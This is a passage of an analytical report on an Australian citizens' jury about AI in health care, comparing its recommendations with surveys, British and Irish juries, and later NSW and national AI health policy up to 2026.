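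Carter's team points to its months of consultation on the remit, and says it would allow more time for outside comment in future. Frost and colleagues add that no process can be completely free of influence. The jurors also didn't simply repeat what they had read, since none of the fifteen recommendations deals with the letter's equally plain warning that health workers tend to forget how to do tasks that AI takes over.

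The recommendations also go beyond the evidence, because Carter let the jurors write rules for health care generally. The team defends this by saying that juries naturally reset the agenda to some extent. In the jury report, they concede the mismatch and add that different cases might have led the jurors to different judgements.

The jurors had studied the benefits and harms of four screening tools, but had no comparable information about other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend treatment. This matters more for some recommendations than for others. Training staff before they use a system and reporting its failures make sense for almost any medical software, but a universal right of access is harder to extend to kinds of AI the jurors had not studied.

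### Medical AI since 2023

The evidence given to the jurors is also dated. They read in the booklet that AI could only use mathematics and statistics to find patterns in data, and most systems could do only a few specific tasks. The four cases fitted this description because each system looked for one disease or, for the Canary app, one group of conditions.

Medical AI can do much more now than when the jury met in 2023. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the company's study, published in *Science*, of MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft compared the system with generalist physicians on simulated patients. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases,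 it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The jurors had come close to asking about such a system. They told Farah Magrabi that diagnosis is a process but all the AI they had seen came as branded products, and asked her whether AI could be a process too.

Some of the jury's recommendations apply unchanged to the newer systems. Recommendation 10, which compares AI with current practice, works for a system that diagnoses many diseases as well as for one that looks for a single disease. Recommendation 14 calls for research on screening tools to reflect real clinical practice, and the same principle would require testing MAI-DxO on real patients before anyone relied on it.

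The recommendations are less helpful for cases where a doctor disagrees with a more accurate AI system. Letting the doctor overrule a system that is right far more often could harm patients, but the booklet mostly presented the opposite danger, that clinicians would defer to a system when it was wrong. Jurors did ask Magrabi whether clinicians' value judgements might distort valid AI results, but they made no recommendation about it.

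### What surveys and discussion groups found

A large survey can estimate how many people hold a view, which a jury of thirty cannot. The main Australian example is *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* (Isbanner, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2022). It uses answers from March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers, who included Carter, combined 2,448 people from a random national sample with 2,000 from an online panel, and weighted the panel's answers to make them more representative. Only the panel answered most of the detailed questions.

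About 60% of respondents supported the development of AI in general and 13% opposed it. Support was much lower for specific uses in health care, which the researchers described with both benefits and drawbacks:

| Use of AI in health care | Support |
|---|---|
| Patients' care depends on whether they share their health records | 42% |
| Doctors cannot explain the system's recommendations | 29% |
| Doctors lose skills because of the system | 27% |

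The loss of doctors' skills drew the most opposition, at 48%, so the jury's failure to make a recommendation about it does not show that Australians are unconcerned.

Respondents rated accuracy as the most important feature of an AI system and cost savings as the least important. When asked to weigh quicker, more convenient and more accurate services against more human contact and discretion, 52% favoured human contact and discretion, 20% favoured the other option, and 28% were in the middle. The paper's summary gives a figure of four in five Australians, but this seems to include the people in the middle. Because the question combined accuracy with speed and convenience, it can't show how many people would accept a less accurate diagnosis to get it from a person.

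Details of the drawbacks seem to have reduced support in the survey, yet the jurors became more supportive after more than two weeks of hearing about benefits and harms. This may be because survey respondents could only accept or reject each use as described, while jurors could attach conditions. The jurors were also volunteers with an interest in the subject, and may have been easier to persuade. The two studies don't provide enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

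Discussion groups are better at bringing out people's reasons. *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight online groups held with 47 Australians in June 2022. Each group met once, for up to two hours. Participants explained their answers to quick polls and discussed a video about an AI symptom checker. By the end, people on both sides tended to move towards "somewhat support". They hoped AI would give patients more information about their own health and help country towns with few doctors. They were firmly against AI making decisions about a person's health or replacing contact with a doctor.

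These participants wanted controls on AI but felt unqualified to say what the controls should be. The jurors, with more time and information, proposed an independent body, compulsory audits and a standard for approval. A jury's main advantage over a short discussion is that it can work out such proposals. The groups were also less representative than the jury in education, since 89% of participants had a degree, compared with 36% of Australians aged 15 to 74.

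The British juries tested a single trade-off in more depth. Over five days, jurors considered whether AI should have to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. In each scenario they chose between three systems:

| Scenario | Less accurate than an expert, full explanation | As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | More accurate than an expert, almost no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
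| Diagnosing a stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching a donated kidney | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Choosing job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

One juror said of the kidney scenario, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". The organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the options clear, so the result applies only where a system really is more accurate than an expert.

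The Australian jury took a similar approach. It wanted proof that a system performs well and disclosure of its flaws, but did not ask for an explanation of each result. The survey seems to conflict with this, because 42% of respondents opposed hospital systems whose recommendations doctors could not explain. The British jurors may have been more accepting because they had spent days on the question, or because the unexplained system was better than an expert.

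The Australian jury differs most clearly from the other studies on human control. Survey respondents leaned towards human contact and discretion, the discussion groups rejected decisions by AI, and the Irish jury wanted people to stay involved. Even the British jurors who accepted an unexplained kidney match thought a doctor should tell the patient and answer questions. The survey and the discussion groups shared researchers with the Australian jury, so they are not fully independent of it, but the Irish and British juries had other organisers.

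The Australian jurors made no recommendation on whether AI should be allowed to diagnose patients alone. They may have thought the matter was already settled, because the booklet told them that a health worker still had to make the final decision. They may also have run out of time. They had listed the loss of human contact among their fears, so the lack of a recommendation is weak evidence that informed Australians would let AI diagnose patients alone.

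## How the recommendations were received and used

In May 2024, the *Medical Journal of Australia* published the jury's recommendations with a commissioned editorial. In the editorial, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Sullivan and Pointon (2024) welcomed the jury as an improvement on the two usual ways of changing policy, which are from the top down with little consultation or from the bottom up through special interest groups. They thought it gave people much more power than a brief consultation does. They found it perhaps surprising that such a varied group welcomed AI, even with conditions.

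Sullivan and Pointon raised doubts that the organisers had already acknowledged. A jury favours people willing to give up their time and leaves out those who would feel uncomfortable taking part. A large national jury also takes a lot of money and planning. Sullivan and Pointon thought the cost could be a worthwhile investment, but said that even a one-day jury can produce good results if the question is well defined. One day would not have been enough for the Australian jury's broad question, since some jurors felt short of time even with eighteen days.

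The editorial makes one claim that the jury does not support. Sullivan and Pointon write that the findings show the public understands that doing nothing about AI is not an option, but the jurors were thirty volunteers who had spent more than two weeks studying AI, so their views do not show what the public understands.

Sullivan and Pointon's own priority was patients' control over their data. They wanted health services to explain how they use data and to get explicit consent before collecting or sharing it. Patients would choose how much to share and with whom, and could take their records from one provider to another. The jury made no recommendation about keeping patients' data out of AI analysis. Sullivan and Pointon conceded that most of what they wanted was not yet technically possible outside dedicated research studies, but added that "we cannot wait". They did not explain how patients'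 data would be protected in the meantime.

They concluded that the jury had been helpful, but that its real value would depend on timely and systematic implementation, with continuing public input. Carter, Frost and colleagues had made a similar case in *Artificial intelligence is already in our hospitals. 5 questions people want answered* (2023), urging regulators to involve the community before writing guidance on AI. In May 2024, Carter told the University of Wollongong's magazine that it was heartening to see so many policy bodies seeking guidance from the recommendations, and added, "This is our chance to get it right." The university had shared the recommendations with government agencies, professional bodies and consumer groups, but sharing them does not show who acted on them.

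### The radiologists' promise

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR), which trains and certifies the doctors who interpret medical scans, made the clearest promise to respond. Before the jury met, the college said it would make an opening statement in Sydney, hear the recommendations on the final day, consider them and respond publicly. According to the University of Wollongong, every juror would receive the response. Three health research centres, from Victoria, New South Wales and Western Australia, also supported the jury as observers and non-financial sponsors, but their joint statement contains no promise to respond.

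No public response from the college to the jury has been found. In May 2024, RANZCR (2024) invited comments on a new position paper about autonomous AI. In October, RANZCR (2024) published its reply to a federal health department consultation on AI in health care. Neither was the public response the college had promised the jurors, though it may have written to them privately.

The college sets standards for radiologists, so it could have responded usefully on training health workers and on directions from professional bodies. It had already published standards of practice for AI by November 2023, and could have explained where these met the jury's recommendations and where they fell short. It could not have created a national charter or changed the rules for approving devices.

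### The national roadmap

The University of Wollongong also says that the recommendations informed the National Policy Roadmap on AI in Healthcare, a set of proposals from an alliance of more than 100 universities, companies, government bodies, and clinical and consumer organisations. The roadmap is not government policy. The alliance launched it in November 2023 at the Melbourne conference where Carter presented the jury's results.

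The jury's recommendations could plausibly have influenced the alliance's roadmap. The jury finished in April 2023, and the alliance held a workshop with more than 30 national organisations that August, so there was time to consider the recommendations. Farah Magrabi, who had explained AI to the jurors, co-chaired the alliance's working group on safety, quality and ethics. At the launch, a reporter for Pulse+IT wrote that the jury's call for high-quality evidence "resonated with" the roadmap.

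The Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare's *A National Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023) does not mention or cite the jury. Several of its proposals resemble the jury's. It would require companies to show regulators that their systems work in real clinics and to disclose whose data they used for training, and it calls for better safety monitoring after approval and a national programme of public education. But these ideas were widely shared, and the alliance, which had surveyed 180 organisations for an earlier roadmap in 2021, could easily have arrived at them without the jury.

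The jury's most distinctive proposal was an independent body, chaired by someone from outside the health system, to manage a national charter. The alliance proposed a national council led by the government, whose members would include health departments and regulators. The jury may have influenced other parts of the roadmap, but not on the recommendation that Carter and colleagues considered the most fundamental.

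### The consumer panel and the taskforce

The university lists two other effects on its webpage about the jury. One is a panel of 12 health consumers from across Australia, chaired by the patient advocate Jen Morris. The webpage links to a report by the panel and to an introductory guide to AI for consumer and community representatives. Morris was the guide's lead author, according to Health Consumers NSW. The organisation held a webinar where Morris presented the guide, Carter spoke about the jury and Aquino spoke about bias.

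The guide is a practical result and contributes in a small way to the community education the jurors wanted. The university does not explain who set up the panel or how the jury's recommendations shaped the panel's work. The panel may have grown directly out of the jury, or the same researchers may have gone on to another project about consumers and AI.

The other listed effect is an invitation to Carter to join the NSW Health AI Taskforce "to facilitate the implementation of the jury recommendations". NSW Health, which runs the public health system in New South Wales, set up the temporary taskforce in February 2024. The membership list in NSW Health's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 22 May 2024, has 31 names, including those of two consumer representatives, but not Carter's.

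The claim could still be true. Carter may have declined the invitation or joined later. The taskforce also had four working groups, according to Justice Health NSW's *Neville Board appointed member of NSW Health AI Taskforce*, and Carter may have been invited to one of those. But NSW Health describes the taskforce's job as guiding the use of AI in public health services and writing a framework for it, and does not mention carrying out the jury's recommendations.

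The taskforce's work led to NSW Health's *Artificial Intelligence Framework*, published in February 2026. NSW Health's *Developing this framework* lists the framework's sources as government requirements, scientific and other literature, advice from a working group, consultation and the alliance's roadmap. It does not name the jury, and it cites the 2021 edition of the roadmap, which the alliance published two years before the jury met. That citation is therefore no evidence that the jury's ideas reached New South Wales through the roadmap, even if the jury influenced the 2023 edition. The ideas could still have arrived through the literature or the working group.

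### Patients' rights in New South Wales

The New South Wales framework matches the jury's recommendations on patients' rights and in some ways goes further. According to NSW Health's *Priority area 1*, health services should tell patients when AI is used in their care and explain in plain language what it does and how well it performs. They should also have a process for patients to challenge the use of AI or its results when it affects their rights. The framework also calls for human oversight. The jury's recommendations include neither human oversight nor a clear duty to tell patients about AI.

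Other parts are close to what the jury did recommend. Services should check that training data represent the people they treat, look for bias, and make sure rural and regional patients benefit too. These similarities are weak evidence of the jury's influence, because consent, fairness and access were concerns in health policy long before the jury met.

The framework covers AI systems already in use as well as new ones, but it applies only to NSW Health's own organisations and staff. According to NSW Health's *Frequently asked questions*, the framework adds to existing laws and approval processes. Before approving any AI system, a service must follow the advice of a specialist team within the state's digital health agency. This gives patients some protection, but the team is part of the health system, so it is not the independent body the jurors wanted.

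### National policy in 2026

Australia still has no national charter for AI in health care and no independent body to manage one. Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2026) write in the alliance's third roadmap, *Don't Walk. Run*, that there is "still no co-ordinated national approach" to the safe and effective use of AI in health care. The government's national AI plan covers all industries, but Coiera and colleagues argue that health care is complex enough to need its own strategy.

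One proposal is for a national expert group that would include consumers, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, industry, health services, researchers and regulators. Its membership would be close to the mix the jury proposed, but the group would only advise the government. IT Brief Australia reports plans for another advisory group on AI in health care, which would also include consumers and industry. Neither group would manage a charter.

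The jurors wanted their charter to protect Australian sovereignty, and Coiera and colleagues share their concern about dependence on foreign companies. At the launch in July 2026, the alliance warned that Australia could become a "hostage to geopolitics" if overseas AI became embedded in its health system, according to The Medical Republic's *Australia risks becoming ‘hostage to geopolitics’ over healthcare AI*. The alliance had already raised the issue in its 2023 roadmap, and the rapid growth of a few large AI companies since then would be enough to explain the stronger warning, even if the jury had no influence on it.

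#### Disclosure before approval

Australian policy partly matches the jury's recommendation that developers disclose a system's training data, flaws and limits before approval. The Therapeutic Goods Administration was already evaluating training data when the jury's report came out, so that practice did not originate with the jury.

The larger gap concerns general-purpose chatbots. Coiera and colleagues point out that people use these for clinical purposes, but the TGA does not scrutinise them because their makers do not explicitly intend them for health care. The jury's recommendation would not close this gap, since it applies only to developers who seek approval. The evidence presented to the jurors had given them little reason to expect that patients would soon describe their symptoms to a general chatbot.

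Developers would also struggle to provide the Australian evidence the jurors wanted. In its 2023 roadmap, the alliance cited a review of 84 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice, published between 2018 and 2023, none of which took place in Australia. The jury allowed overseas data where there was a good reason, and with so few local trials, overseas data could easily become the norm.

#### Monitoring after approval

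Policy falls furthest short of the jury's recommendations on compulsory monitoring, auditing and reporting. According to Coiera and colleagues, manufacturers report incidents involving medical devices to the TGA, while each state runs its own system for reporting harm to patients. General practices have no formal system for reporting such harm. If the same AI tool made the same mistake in a Brisbane hospital, a Perth hospital and a country clinic, perhaps nobody would see all three cases.

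The alliance asked for links between these systems in 2023 and was still asking for them in 2026. Linking them would help regulators find dangerous products but would not fully meet the jury's recommendation. The jurors also wanted reports on benefits, and incident-reporting systems do not record benefits such as AI finding a patient's disease early.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (ACSQHC), which sets standards for health services, released guidance for clinicians in August 2025. In a presentation in May 2026, it was still proposing guidance for the organisations that run hospitals and clinics (ACSQHC 2026). Guidance falls short of the compulsory audits the jurors had asked for. Coiera and colleagues want independent reviews of how health services manage AI, perhaps as part of the accreditation process that the commission already runs. Such reviews would come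 much closer to what the jurors wanted.

#### Choice

Coiera and colleagues treat patients' freedom to refuse AI as an open question for national ethics guidelines. They would respect a patient's conscientious objection where a choice is possible, but sometimes it isn't. An MRI scanner, for example, contains many algorithms, and anyone who agrees to the scan has in effect agreed to them. Patients can more easily refuse software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes, although the clinic might then refuse to treat them. A right to refuse AI would need to cover both cases, which the jury's recommendations don't address.

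### Why no government had to respond

Frost and colleagues, who organised the jury, write that it had limited effect on policy partly because few policymakers took part. The reference group advising on the jury's design included only one policy expert. The organisers would have preferred the officials responsible for the relevant policies to be involved from the start and to commit to responding. A research grant paid for the jury, and no government had asked for its advice, so no department was obliged to explain why it accepted or rejected a recommendation.

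The evaluators also discussed a risk of involving officials, which is that people who will have to carry out the recommendations might try to steer the question towards answers that suit them. But an official can promise a written reply without helping to choose the question, the speakers or the evidence. The radiologists' college had offered something like this, so the organisers could have asked government agencies for the same.

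No single agency could have answered all fifteen recommendations, and the charter did not clearly belong to any agency. The TGA regulates devices, the commission oversees the quality of care, and the states run the public hospitals. Coiera and colleagues describe significant gaps and overlaps between the national agencies' responsibilities.
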